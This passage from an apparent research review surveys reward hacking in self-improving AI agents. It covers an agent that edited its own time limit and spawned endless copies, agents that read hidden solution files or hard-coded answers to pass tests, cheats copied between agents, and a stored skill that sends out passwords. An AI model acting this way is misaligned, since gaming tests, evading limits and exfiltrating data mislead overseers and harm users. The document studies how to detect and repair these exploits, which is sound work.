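ACES, the puzzle-writing system whose labelling model accepted false descriptions, sorted its puzzles into an archive with one compartment for each combination of programming skills. Dharna and colleagues report that, in a test starting from only three puzzles, false labels filled most of the compartments. The archive looked varied, but much of it was simple, unrelated code, so counting full compartments would have greatly overstated the system's progress.

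### Research agents and training runs

The AI Scientist, another system from Sakana AI and its academic partners, is designed to automate a whole machine-learning project, from the idea to the finished paper. The developers gave each experiment a two-hour limit. In one run, the experiment exceeded the limit, and the agent edited the code to allow four hours instead of making the experiment faster. In another, it made the script launch itself, which started endless copies and caused a crash.

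Both tricks were attempts to get round a constraint, and it isn't clear that they improved the agent's results. The developers found them easy to spot in the code. There is no sign that the system saved either trick for its next project. A research agent with a skill library might have saved one, perhaps under a title like "what to do when an experiment times out".

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* measures this kind of behaviour systematically, across thousands of trajectories in which agents repeatedly revise code to improve GPU kernels or algorithms. It tests three frontier models in five agent configurations. The researchers evaluate the code on real tasks that the agents can't see, so a practice score that rises without a matching gain on those tasks suggests a hack. Most of the anecdotes in this section lack this separation between the practice signal and an outside check.

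Further cases come from training runs, although there the model's learning is stored in its weights. Adams, Patankar and Martin, in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, describe one at the AI company Poolside. Over a weekend, a model in training improved by 20% on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software-repair tasks, and reached about 64%, which would have put it first on the public leaderboard, ahead of much larger models. Staff were suspicious because its scores on other benchmarks hadn't changed, and they found that the task files still contained the project's full version history, the same kind of leak that Zarov and colleagues had to fix.

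The Poolside team noticed the problem because they could compare results with other benchmarks. A rise on only one benchmark doesn't prove a hack, but it is easy to check for, even without knowing what the exploit might be. This comparison isn't possible when an agent practises in a single environment.

Similar problems occur when models are trained to write kernels. *Kevin* (2025) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning on 180 KernelBench tasks. Reward hacking was common, and the model sometimes copied the reference code instead of writing a kernel. The developers studied these failures and added strict rules to block them. Different models, trained or prompted in different ways, have exploited the same benchmark, which suggests that flaws in the tasks matter more than the tendencies of any one system.

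### The NetHack agent

The best-known older example comes from *Motif* (Klissarov et al., 2023), in which a NetHack agent ate yellow mold to hallucinate the Oracle. The agent's reward came from a language model that compared pairs of game messages and chose the one that suggested more progress. According to Dharna and colleagues, the researchers realised that the 40% success rate was false only when they examined the trajectories.

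The trick of eating a hallucinogenic mold and waiting for the Oracle was stored only in the network's weights, as was the Minecraft agent's trick with phantom crafting tables. The agent repeated it from game to game because training had made it likely. Most reviewers would question such an instruction if they saw it in a skill file, but the AI CUDA Engineer's kernels show that a written exploit isn't always so obvious.

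### How far each exploit got

In this table, "reuse" means a later attempt drew on the stored exploit. "By design" means the system normally stores or reuses whatever scores well, but nobody has published the history of any particular exploit.

| Case | Discovery | Storage | Reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, version 114 | Yes | Yes, in the archive of agent versions | Not reported |
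| AI CUDA Engineer | Yes | Very probably, among the kernels counted as correct | By design |
| FunSearch | Yes | By design | By design |
| AlphaEvolve | Yes | By design | By design |
| Rainbow Teaming | Yes | Yes, the archive filled with false successes | Probably, within the same search |
| ACES | Yes | Yes, in most compartments of the archive | Not reported |
| The AI Scientist | Yes, as attempts to avoid a time limit | Not reported | Not reported |
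| Poolside's training run | Yes | In weights only | Repeated during training |
| NetHack agent | Yes | In weights only | Repeated from game to game |

Nobody planted any of these exploits, so the cases are good evidence that learning systems can discover exploits themselves. No case documents an agent discovering an identifiable exploit, saving it as a file and then loading it on a later task. Rainbow Teaming comes closest. The two trained models found an exploit, retained it and repeated it, but did not save it as a procedure that another agent could use.

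The gap in the last column may reflect record-keeping more than how often reuse happens. To fill it, a team has to notice the exploit, keep the stored item and log every later attempt that used it, but most teams understandably fix the grader and start again. The Darwin Gödel Machine is an exception worth following up, because its archive records which version each new one came from. It would take very little work to check whether version 114 had descendants and whether they also lacked the markers it was missing.

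## What happens after an exploit is stored

An exploit in a skill library does nothing until an agent uses it. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three steps between a bad procedure and later harm: authoring (the system writes the procedure into a skill), retrieval and execution. The paper introduces a test that records each step separately.

The rates of the three steps multiply. Suppose the editor saves the one-line `place_order` in half of all libraries, the system retrieves it for 40% of purchases where it is available, and the agent follows it 75% of the time. Then 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.75 = 15% of later purchases fail. An editor that always saves the exploit and an agent that usually ignores it could produce the same 15%, but engineers would need a different fix.

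No reported case documents the whole path, so researchers plant something at the start and watch what happens next. The planted items range from a bug in a game to a request for something harmful, which limits what we can learn about self-practice from each experiment.

### An exploit remembered from game to game

Roth and colleagues planted flaws in their benchmark, Hack-Verifiable TextArena, and left the agents to find them. The benchmark puts a small simulated file system next to a text game. The file system contains the hidden solution files mentioned earlier and the game's source code, which has a bug. In Wordle, the bug fills out any guess that is too short with letters from the secret word. Because the researchers know where every flaw is, a program can record each use of one without a judge model.

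They first made three games harder by cutting the number of guesses in Wordle from six to two, raising the number of discs in Tower of Hanoi from three to seven, and shuffling a sliding-tile puzzle more thoroughly. Five models played each game ten times at each of five levels. For most models and games, the share of runs with an exploit rose with every step in difficulty. The earlier arithmetic held the exploit rate fixed as honest success became rarer, but in these games the exploit rate also rose, which would fill a library with exploits even faster.

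The repeated Wordle hacks mentioned earlier come from a test of memory. The agents played ten games in a row and remembered everything from the previous ones. The only exploit available was the solution file. GPT-5 Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each played 20 of these series. They often played several games before first opening the file, but almost always used it after that. The other two models, Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5, never exploited the game in this setup.

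The memory in this test was the whole conversation rather than a saved skill. The test involved no selection of what to save or load, so it covers only the last step, following a known exploit. Some of the repetition may also reflect a general readiness to exploit, since the series in which a model had already opened the file are the ones where it was most inclined to open it.

A further test suggests that exploitation depends heavily on knowing where to look. Roth and colleagues hid the solution file at six levels of difficulty, from a location given in the prompt to an encrypted file among many decoys. Exploits became rarer as the file became harder to find. The drop was sharpest for Qwen and Kimi, which used the file in every run when the prompt told them where it was and never when they had to look for it.

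A saved skill could have the same effect as that prompt. If one agent writes "the answer is in this file" into a shared library, a model that would never have searched for the file learns where it is. A model may take a location in its prompt as permission to read the file, but it could easily take an instruction in a skill the same way.

### Harmful procedures in a skill library

Mao and colleagues tested actual skill libraries with their benchmark, SkillMisevo-Bench, which has 525 tasks in 25 sequences of 21. Each sequence alternates three blocks of malicious tasks with three blocks of related harmless ones. Each block has three tasks, and the system updates its skills after every block. The sequence ends with three harmless tasks in a new session. Every task starts with a fresh conversation and an empty machine, so only the skill library persists between tasks.

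Nine of the benchmark's 21 tasks directly ask for something harmful, so the agent doesn't have to discover anything. The resulting skills are harmful, but they aren't exploits, because they do what the first user asked. The benchmark therefore tests whether a bad procedure persists after the instruction that produced it is gone. It doesn't measure how often agents would find such a procedure themselves.

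In one example, a user asks for a Git hook, a script that runs automatically when a programmer switches versions of a project. The user wants the hook to read the project's local settings, which can include passwords, and send them to an outside address. The user also asks the agent to save this as the standard convention, and the system stores it as a skill for hooks that synchronise settings. In a new session, a different task calls for the standard hooks for a fresh copy of a project, including the usual synchronisation. The agent loads the skill and writes a hook that sends the settings out. Without a skill library, the same agent writes a hook that only copies local templates.

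The researchers combined each of four agents (Claude Code, Codex, Hermes and OpenClaw) with each of five methods of updating skills, and also tested Hermes's built-in method, for a total of 21 combinations. All of them ran the model MiniMax-M2.7. A judge model rated how unsafe each skill was.

| Step | Combinations in which it happened |
|---|---|
| The system wrote an unsafe skill | 21 of 21 |
| The system retrieved an unsafe skill in the new session | 19 of 21 |
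| The agent caused harm in the new session | 15 of 21 |

A second, independent judge put the last figure at 14.

The chain broke at different steps depending on the method and the agent. On OpenClaw, the SkillOpt method wrote unsafe skills that applied very broadly, but the agent never retrieved them. EvoSkill, which learns from failed tasks, completed all three steps on every agent and caused harm in 25.3% to 30.7% of new-session tasks. AutoSkill's rate ranged from 14.7% on OpenClaw to 29.3% on Codex, so the same method can cause harm about twice as often with a different agent.

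Retrieval records are less reliable than the definitions suggest. With EvoSkill on OpenClaw, 28.0% of the 75 new-session tasks ended in harm, but the system recorded an unsafe retrieval in only 25.3%, so at least two tasks ended in harm without a recorded unsafe retrieval. In a Codex example, the agent caused harm after the system had placed skill text in its context, although the system had no record of the agent selecting an unsafe skill.

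Some of the harmful skills were also useful, which makes them harder to remove. In 12 of the 15 combinations that caused harm, the agent with a library completed more of the harmless tasks than the agent without one. One task asked for a container set-up, including its usual registration step. The agent with a library finished the job, which the other agent failed to do because it wrote no file, but the registration step also sent out every setting on the machine. An editor that deletes only skills with low success rates would keep this skill.

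Mao and colleagues wrote the harmless tasks to use the same tools as the malicious ones and similar wording, so a similarity search has a good chance of retrieving the unsafe skill. In a large library of unrelated skills, the system might load that skill much less often.

### Harm without malicious practice

To check where the harm came from, the researchers replaced every malicious block with harmless tasks and repeated all 21 combinations. The average rate of harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%, while the share of completed tasks hardly changed (50.1% with malicious practice and 52.9% without). This is strong evidence that the malicious tasks caused most of the harm.

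The averages are more informative than the count of 15 combinations, because even in the control, 12 of the 21 combinations had at least one harmful result. Many of these may be errors by the judge. When three people labelled a sample of trajectories, the judge had wrongly marked 12 of about 270 harmless ones as harmful. The sample deliberately included borderline cases, so the judge's usual error rate is probably lower, but one or two harmful verdicts in 75 tasks are still very weak evidence of harm.

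Another test in the paper seems to contradict the control, because harm was already at 16.0% before any malicious practice. That figure averages only two combinations, Claude Code with AutoSkill (6.7%) and Hermes with its built-in method (25.3%). Neither had practised or learned any skills yet, so skills can't explain the harm. But an agent with an empty library ought to behave like the agent without a library, which caused almost no harm in the main experiment.

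Mao and colleagues don't explain the difference. The Hermes figure amounts to 19 harmful tasks out of 75, too many to be chance if the true rate is near zero. The set-up or the judging probably differed between the two experiments.

The average rose to 35.3% after three malicious tasks and to 41.3% after all nine. The direction of the increase fits the control, and most of it came from the first three tasks. But the baseline is unexplained, so the size of the increase is uncertain, and the full 35.3% can't be attributed to those three tasks.

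Timing mattered too. When the malicious tasks came first, 40.7% of the harmless practice tasks ended in harm, compared with 19.8% when they came last. The harm in the new session was similar either way. An unsafe skill that enters the library early simply has more later tasks to affect. Mixing harmless tasks into the same updates didn't remove it. (Mao and colleagues also propose a safeguard, SafeEvolve, which checks skills both when a system writes them and when it retrieves them.)

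### Cheats copied between agents

An agent may follow a stored exploit because it comes with a record of success. The earlier experiments on memories of user approval suggest this, and Vaid (2026) tested it with programming tasks in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. The study included 17 experiments and 20,111 agents, counting each model session once per round, and about 80% of the agents ran GPT-5.6 Luna.

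In every main task, one of the tests that the agent can see deliberately expects a wrong answer, so a correct program always fails it. The instructions forbid special treatment of test inputs and tell the agent to stop and explain if it can't complete the task. An agent that passes the faulty test, for example by hard-coding the wrong answer, has therefore broken an explicit rule.

Agents working alone cheated in 7% of cases. Agents in teams could read a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round, marked as accepted or rejected. In the first round this record was empty, but 33% of agents cheated. The cause was a sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. When agents had an empty team record without that sentence, 4 of 68 cheated.

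Nobody planted the first cheats in that experiment, though Vaid planted them in most of the others. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting a cheat reduced copying but didn't stop it. In one experiment that changed only the cheat's label, nearly every agent copied the cheat when the record marked it as accepted, and most still did when the record marked it as rejected. In another, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered the copying rate from 96% to 68%. A reviewing agent did better. It rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record still cheated.

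Agents probably copy stored cheats for two reasons. An accepted cheat looks like permission, and agents often gave the acceptance as their reason for copying. Any cheat in the record, accepted or not, also shows a way to pass a test that no honest program can pass. This second reason is a concern for libraries that keep failed attempts as warnings, because an agent that reads "don't open the confirmation page directly" learns that the page can be opened directly.

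For a skill library, it matters more whether a cheat carries over to a new task, and that effect was weaker. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to a second problem with an empty record. Within the same conversation, 70% of them cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. With 168 agents in each group, the seven-point gap could be due to chance.

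The notes are the part of the study most like a saved skill, so this is decent evidence that writing down a bad habit doesn't automatically preserve it. A skill editor might preserve more of it, because its purpose is to turn a successful attempt into a procedure for the next one.

Agents were also slightly less likely to copy a cheat when Vaid presented it as their own earlier attempt. In that case 72 of 84 copied it, compared with all 84 when it came from a teammate. The lower rate is more relevant to self-practice, where an agent mostly reads its own earlier work, but it is still very high.

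Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the code of six neighbours without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated in 44% of cases, compared with 2% for the others. On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. A cheat can spread through a large group, but whether it does may depend heavily on the task.

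Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it was shown a teammate's accepted cheat. GPT-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% to 86% when a single accepted cheat appeared in its record.

### Shared code, memory and plans

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) studied a similar spread, but planted the exploit in one agent's training. They first trained small models on almost 47,000 invented documents about coding environments. The documents described tricks for fooling pytest, a common testing tool, and called these tricks misaligned. After ordinary instruction training, the models practised hard programming problems and were rewarded for passing tests that the tricks could fool.

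Two of the trained models became the source agents. One, based on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, mostly added a settings file that reports every test as passed. The other, based on Gemma-3-12B, mostly ended the program before the tests could fail. Sources that had only one stage of training, either the documents or the practice, passed on almost nothing.

Other agents then solved 163 new problems with the source's work available. In the shared-code test, each agent received up to ten of the source's passing programs, all written for other tasks. Its prompt described them as part of the team's library of solutions that had passed the grader, a setup very close to a skill library. In the shared-memory test, the source and the other agent both worked on a series of tasks, and the system saved their programs and results for later rounds.

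Hu and colleagues count a program as a hack if it contains one of the known tricks, passes the weak grader, and fails a stricter one. The table gives the share of each receiving agent's programs that were hacks, with ten examples in the shared-code test.

| Receiving agent | Shared code, settings file | Shared code, early exit | Shared memory, settings file | Shared memory, early exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
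| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 18.6% | 28.7% | 13.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 76.7% | 19.1% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.7% | 14.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9% | 15.6% | 16.0% | 19.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 12.1% | 11.1% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Copying rates varied widely between models, even those from the same developer. Claude Opus 4.7 copied the settings file more than any other model, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely did. GPT-5.5 almost never copied either trick, although several OpenAI models copied readily in Vaid's experiments. The instructions may explain some of that contrast, since Vaid's agents had an explicit rule against cheating and these agents didn't. Several of the smaller models also almost never copied, perhaps because they couldn't reproduce the trick.

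The settings file probably spread more easily because it looks like ordinary test setup that any project might reuse, whereas a bare exit command has no obvious connection to the task. Shared memory spread both tricks less for most models, possibly because it also contained the receiving agent's own honest programs.

A low rate of copying on the first attempt can be misleading. In another test, agents whose first program failed could see the error messages and try again, up to eight rounds in all. With ten examples of the settings file, GPT-5.5 produced a hack in 24.9% of these cases. Practice loops that allow several attempts, as Voyager's does, could produce exploits that would not appear in a single attempt.

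The exploits also spread through plain text. Hu and colleagues had the source agents write plans for other agents to turn into code. With one attempt and plans from the Qwen source, Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced hacks on 10.2% of problems and Llama-3.3-70B on 16.0%. Neither produced any with plans from a normally trained model. Removing the code from a skill and keeping only the written advice therefore does not reliably stop an exploit from spreading.

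An exploit can become more convincing as agents pass it on. The researchers set up chains of six agents, in which each saw only passing programs from the agent before it. On hard tasks, chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro that began with the early-exit trick used it more and more, and wrote increasingly persuasive comments to justify it. Qwen3-235B copied the trick in 87.1% of its programs when given ten examples from the last agent in the chain, compared with 15.6% when the examples came from the original source. A skill editor that adds a sensible-sounding explanation to every procedure might have the same effect.

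### When the share of exploits grows

Hu and colleagues also prove a theorem about when a small share of exploits grows from one agent to the next. It uses four quantities:

- xₜ is the share of hacks among the passing programs at step t.
- k is the number of earlier programs that the agent sees on each attempt.
- θ₁ is the probability that the agent writes a hack when exactly one of those k programs is a hack.
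- u₀ is the probability that it passes without a hack when none of them is.

Under the theorem's assumptions,

xₜ₊₁ = R xₜ + O(xₜ²), where R = kθ₁ / u₀

The last term, O(xₜ²), is negligible when xₜ is small. A small share of hacks therefore shrinks if R is below 1 and grows if R is above 1.

When hacks are rare, the chance that an agent sees one among k programs is about kxₜ, so the fraction of its attempts that produce a new hack is about kxₜθ₁. The fraction that pass in some other way is about u₀. Dividing the first fraction by the second gives the formula for the new share of hacks.

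Suppose an agent sees five earlier programs on each attempt, and on average 2% of these programs are hacks. When it sees a hack, it copies the trick one time in ten.

| Out of 1,000 attempts | Easier tasks, u₀ = 0.8 | Harder tasks, u₀ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that show the agent a hack | about 100 | about 100 |
| New hacks | about 10 | about 10 |
| Other passing programs | about 800 | about 200 |
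| New share of hacks | about 1.2% | about 4.8% |
| R | 0.625 | 2.5 |

The agent is equally likely to copy a hack on easier and harder tasks. On the easier tasks, it produces enough honest work that hacks become a smaller share of its stored skills despite the copying. It produces too little honest work on the harder tasks for this to happen.

The researchers used the early-exit trick to measure R for two Gemini models. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard tasks, R was 3.40 (95% confidence interval 1.44 to 6.34) when the example hack came with a comment justifying it. R was below 1 without the justification and in all the other cases they measured. Consistent with these values, the real chains grew only for Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard tasks.

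The researchers then tested the dilution effect directly by adding correct programs to the pool that agents passed on. The formula predicted that hacks would stop growing once the added programs made up about 53% of the candidates. Hacks grew with no added programs, persisted at 36%, and declined at 53% and 69%. There were only three chains at each level, but the test is a good one because it varied the amount of correct work without changing the agent.

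If a check between agents accepts a fraction a_H of hacks and a fraction a_N of other passing programs, it changes R to R × a_H / a_N. With R at 2.5, the check keeps a small share of hacks from growing if it accepts hacks less than 40% as often as other passing programs. If it accepts both equally often, R stays the same.

R describes only what happens when hacks are rare. A pool that already contains many hacks can keep getting worse even if R is below 1, because an agent that sees four hacks may be far more likely to copy one than an agent that sees only one.

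### Applying the theorem to a skill library

A skill library satisfies some of the theorem's assumptions and breaks others.

| Assumption | In a skill library |
|---|---|
| Only passing work moves on | Usually true, though some libraries also keep lessons from failures |
| The agent sees a fixed number of earlier items | Often true, as with Voyager's five skills |
| The chance of copying depends only on how many of them are exploits | Doubtful, because wording and justification matter |
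| The agent never exploits without seeing an example | False if the agent can discover exploits in practice |
| Each step uses only work from the step before | False for most libraries, which keep old skills |
| The system draws the items at random | False, because it searches for skills that resemble the task |

Keeping old skills slows the growth or decline of exploits but does not move the tipping point. Suppose a fraction w of the library is new in each round and the theorem's other assumptions hold. While exploits are a small share of the library, that share is multiplied by about 1 + w(R − 1) each round. If one skill in ten is new and R is 2.5, the factor is 1.15, and the share doubles in about five rounds. If R is 0.625, the factor is about 0.96, and the share takes about 18 rounds to halve, during which the exploits could still do a lot of damage.

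In self-practice, an agent can spontaneously discover a new exploit in any round, so the share of exploits settles above zero even when R is well below 1. The theorem allows exploits to die out because it assumes that no new ones are found.

Random drawing is the least realistic of these assumptions. A system that searches for skills by similarity will almost never retrieve an exploit for unrelated tasks, but will very likely retrieve it for tasks that match its description. If the one-line `place_order` were the only exploit among fifty skills, it would make up 2% of the library, but the system would probably retrieve it for nearly every purchase.

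## Testing a skill by changing the tasks, the environment or the grader

An engineer who inherits a skill library can't see why each skill was added unless the library records where its skills came from, but the engineer can rerun the skills. The most informative reruns leave the skill file unchanged and change something the skill should not depend on. A skill for buying things should still work when the task is to buy a lamp instead of a kettle, when the page has a different layout, and when the grader counts paid orders instead of checking the last page in the browser. If the skill fails after one of these changes, it was probably relying on whatever changed.

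One way to test a skill is to repair a suspected flaw, as in the counterfactual definition of an exploit. Other changes are easier to make because they don't require knowing what the flaw is, but their results are harder to interpret.

### New tasks

In *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?*, Piao, Wang and Chen compared six ways of writing skills on six benchmarks, with tasks that included editing spreadsheets, repairing software and answering health questions. Five of the methods revise a skill over up to 20 rounds of practice, and the sixth writes it once. All six methods used the same model, Qwen3-Coder-480B. The researchers hid the test tasks until each method had selected its final skill.

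They compared each skill with the same agent working without one:

G_train = 100 × [a_train(s) − a_train(s∅)]

G_test = 100 × [a_test(s) − a_test(s∅)]

Retention = G_test − G_train

Here a is the success rate on a set of tasks, s is the skill, and s∅ means no skill. If a skill helps in practice and its retention is zero or more, the whole gain carried over to the test tasks. Negative retention means the skill overfits.

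The no-skill scores are there because the test tasks may simply be harder. This was the case for spreadsheets, where a method called EvoSkill produced these results:

| | Practice tasks | Test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Without a skill | 42.5% | 27.5% |
| With the skill | 60.0% | 30.0% |
| Gain from the skill | 17.5 points | 2.5 points |

The agent with the skill scored 30 points lower on the test tasks than in practice, but the agent without it also dropped by 15 points. Retention is therefore −15.0 points, the lowest in the study.

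Of the 36 combinations of method and benchmark, 21 produced a skill that helped the agent during practice. Five of these skills kept the whole gain on the test tasks, 13 kept part of it and three kept none. In 10 of the 36 combinations, the agent did worse on the test tasks with the skill than without it.

The counts of five and three depend on tiny differences. Four of the five skills that kept everything did so by less than half a point. The fifth, an EvoSkill skill for data analysis, solved one more of the 17 clinical test tasks than the agent without a skill. It is also one of the three that kept nothing, because the researchers tested it separately on bioinformatics tasks, where it made no difference. The evidence that practice scores tend to overstate a skill's value is much stronger than the evidence for either count.

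The skills that transferred badly often applied a detail of one task to all tasks. In one run, an edit changed "create a summary file when one is required" into an instruction to always create one. This edit raised practice success by 5 points but lowered test success by 5. An earlier edit in the same run, which added general checks on files and data, raised practice success by 2.5 points and test success by 10, so choosing between the two by practice score would have favored the worse edit.

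Skills can overfit without any flaw in the grader, and the researchers don't describe the overfitted skills as exploits. Each benchmark also graded practice and test tasks the same way, so the study could easily have missed a skill that exploited the grader.

### Reading the skill instead of running it

Running every skill on new tasks is expensive, so the researchers checked whether a judge model could predict the results from each skill's text. GPT-5.6 Sol scored each finished skill on five questions, such as whether it describes a reusable procedure or hard-codes the details of particular tasks. The judge's prompt also capped the generality score if a skill presented evaluator-specific tricks as general rules.

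The judge's ranking agreed with the test results on 108 of 126 pairs of skills, or 86%. Thirty-six of the 126 pairs involve the researchers' own method, GSO. It keeps a guide to writing skills and writes a new skill for every task. GSO had the best test score on all six benchmarks, so a judge that favored its guide for any reason would get all 36 pairs right. If the judge did get all 36 right, it was still right on 72 of the other 90 pairs, so its agreement on those pairs was at least 80%.

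It did much worse on spreadsheets, where overfitting was most severe. There it ranked 13 of 21 pairs correctly, including all six with GSO. It ranked only 7 of the 15 pairs of ordinary skills correctly, which is about chance.

The judge was also poor at predicting the effect of a single edit. Across 45 edits, the correlation between its prediction and the change in test score was 0.39 for spreadsheets and about zero for data analysis. It predicted that both of the summary-file run's edits would do harm, but one of them helped a lot. An editor could use such a judge to decide which finished skills to examine first, but it would still have to run each edit to see whether it works.

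### Held-out tasks with the same flaw

New tasks don't expose an exploit if they contain the flaw it depends on. Suppose the engineers hold back some purchase tasks during practice, then use them to test the web-shop skills with the original grader. These tasks are a little harder, perhaps because the addresses are longer.

| | Practice purchases | Hidden purchases | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
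| No skill | 60% | 50% | |
| Original skill | 90% | 80% | 0 |
| One-line skill | 100% | 100% | +10 |

The one-line skill has the best score on both sets and the best retention. Its retention is positive because opening the confirmation page is just as easy when the purchase is hard.

Practice and test tasks often share flaws because the same software builds both. For example, *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) notes that the leaked version histories described earlier can result from incorrect processing when engineers turn public projects into repair tasks. Such a mistake can affect every project in the collection, so splitting the projects into practice and test sets would not help.

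Zarov and colleagues found such a leak in SWE-Gym, a public set of repair tasks. Another public environment, released by MiMo, had reference solutions on a separate branch of the code in the agent's workspace. An agent using a skill with the instruction "search the other branches for a finished version" could pass held-out tasks from such an environment without fixing anything.

Carefully separating practice tasks from test tasks doesn't remove this problem. *GDPevo* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 240 office tasks in 24 groups. Each group has five practice tasks and five test tasks in one shared environment, such as a medical-records system. The test tasks combine company rules that appear separately in practice, so an agent can't pass by memorising answers. Every attempt runs in its own container, and reviewers look for leaked answers. With skills, agents scored up to 16.44 points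 higher on the test tasks. These precautions make memorisation an unlikely explanation for this gain, but a bug in a shared records system would help an agent equally in practice and in the test.

Moving a skill to a different environment would remove the flaw, but it would also remove the benefit of any legitimate information the skill contains about the first environment. Zhou and colleagues moved skills between three business areas. When the agent had written the skills from worked answers, five of the six moves lowered the score, by up to 5 points. The skills contained one company's rules, which there was no reason to expect would work at another.

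Hidden tests can also miss the same inputs as the visible ones. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld) held back 30% of the test cases for each programming problem, up to ten, and then checked the results by hand. On the 145 problems with sound checkers, six of Claude Code's programs passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones. Four had taken shortcuts, and two were honest attempts that missed something. Three more programs with shortcuts passed all the tests because the test cases covered the possible inputs unevenly.

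Those three used rough heuristics rather than stored answers. No program with hard-coded answers passed all the hidden cases on these problems, so hidden cases seem to catch plain memorisation. They can also catch other exploits if the loophole exists only during practice. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) reports training runs in which practice accuracy rose sharply while test accuracy stagnated or fluctuated, and attributes the gap to loopholes the model had learned to exploit.

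### A changed environment

*SkillShift-Bench* (Chen, Zhou and Li, 2026) keeps the tasks the same and changes the websites. Its 355 tasks use copies of GitLab (software projects), Magento (online shops) and WordPress (publishing). An agent learns skills on one version of a site and then uses them on another. The second version is a much later release for GitLab and Magento, and the same site with a different theme for WordPress.

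The goal, the objects involved (such as products or user accounts), the functions the task needs, and the success criteria all stay constant. The researchers also checked by hand that each task still had a solution under every condition.

They made two further changes to both versions of each site. One changed how pages looked and the underlying labels that a script might use to find a button. The other covered the page with a pop-up that the agent had to close before continuing.

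One of the four methods they tested, ASI, saves skills as Python functions. The table gives its average results with three different models.

| Condition | Success rate | Skill calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| Original version | 53.65% | 0.18 |
| Original version with a pop-up | 24.43% | 0.29 |
| New version | 41.84% | 0.10 |
| New version with a pop-up | 15.79% | 0.05 |

The failures that Chen and colleagues describe look like brittleness, though skills that exploited quirks of the original sites might also have caused a fall from 54% to 16%. A brittle skill does the task properly but assumes details that can change. In one Magento task, the agent had to find the newest pending order. After the change in appearance, the status filter was a table header instead of a menu, so the agent's attempts to select from it failed until it ran out of steps. In another task, a pop-up blocked a link to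 some product reviews. The agent noticed that something was wrong and asked whether it could proceed, but never closed the pop-up.

In both cases the agent had found the right answer on the original site. The skills failed because the changes, which did not involve the grader, made a legitimate step harder.

At least 15 points of the 38-point fall must have come from tasks on which the agent called no skill under either condition, so pop-ups evidently cause trouble for the agent itself. On the original sites the agent called an average of 0.18 skills per task, so it used a skill on at most 18% of tasks. On the new versions with a pop-up, the limit is 5%. Even if these two sets of tasks didn't overlap and every task in them went from success to failure, they would explain only 23 points of the fall.

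An agent without a skill library would help to measure this, but the main comparison doesn't include one. If it did, the retention formula would work here too, with the original and changed sites in place of the practice and test tasks. *Evolving Together, Failing Apart* (2026) instead keeps the tasks the same and rewrites or removes the skills. Each task then has its own comparison, which makes it much easier to tell whether a skill contributed to the result.

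Chen and colleagues relearned the skills on the new version of Magento. With a pop-up, the agent succeeded on 14.91% of tasks using the new skills and 16.67% using the old ones. If quirks of the old site had been the main problem, the new skills should have helped. The result comes from only one site, but it fits the view that the pop-up was the main obstacle.

When a skill fails after a redesign, an engineer can often tell whether it was brittle or an exploit by trying to update it. A brittle skill usually needs only a new way to find a button, while an exploit can't be repaired like this because it never contained a legitimate way to do the task.

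### Repairing the flaw

A repair should change only the suspected flaw, unlike a redesign, which changes many things at once. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) developed a procedure for making such repairs at Scale AI, described in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*. They audited 3,810 successful trajectories from five benchmarks for successes that the agents hadn't earned. Many of the exploits they confirmed used reference solutions that agents had found in version history.

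The procedure has four steps:

1. Identify what the agent exploited and make the smallest change that blocks it.
2. Rebuild the task and replay the recorded exploit, which should now fail.
3. Run the reference solution and other honest solutions, which should still pass.
4. Let agents attempt the repaired task from scratch, and audit any that pass.

The third step is needed because a repair that breaks the task would also stop the exploit. If no agent can pass the repaired task honestly, Luo and colleagues consider the flaw sealed but don't yet approve the task for reuse.

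The fourth step guards against a repair that stops one exploit but leaves agents another way to get the same information. This happened in three case studies, where agents could still reach the information after a repair stopped the recorded exploit. After the final repairs, no attempt reached it, and the judges considered every success legitimate. Three cases are too few to show how often a first repair fails, but they are a good reason not to stop at the second step.

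Replaying a saved skill file can give a different result from letting an agent use it freely. If the one-line `place_order` fails after the engineers repair the confirmation page, the file depended on how the page behaved before the repair. An agent that loads the same file might see the failure, fill in the checkout form by itself and buy the kettle. The purchase would be real, but the skill would not have produced it, so the engineers need to record which steps came from the file.

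Scores can also fall because a model has stopped using exploits. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software-repair tasks, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer tasks than Fable 5, and Luo and colleagues had found exploits in Fable 5's solutions to 12 of those 13. A skill library that loses its exploits may likewise score lower on the old grader while completing as many tasks as before.

Someone must already suspect a flaw to repair it. Planting the flaws avoids this problem, but Roth and colleagues note that their version of the method assumes the environment has no other bugs.

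### A stricter grader

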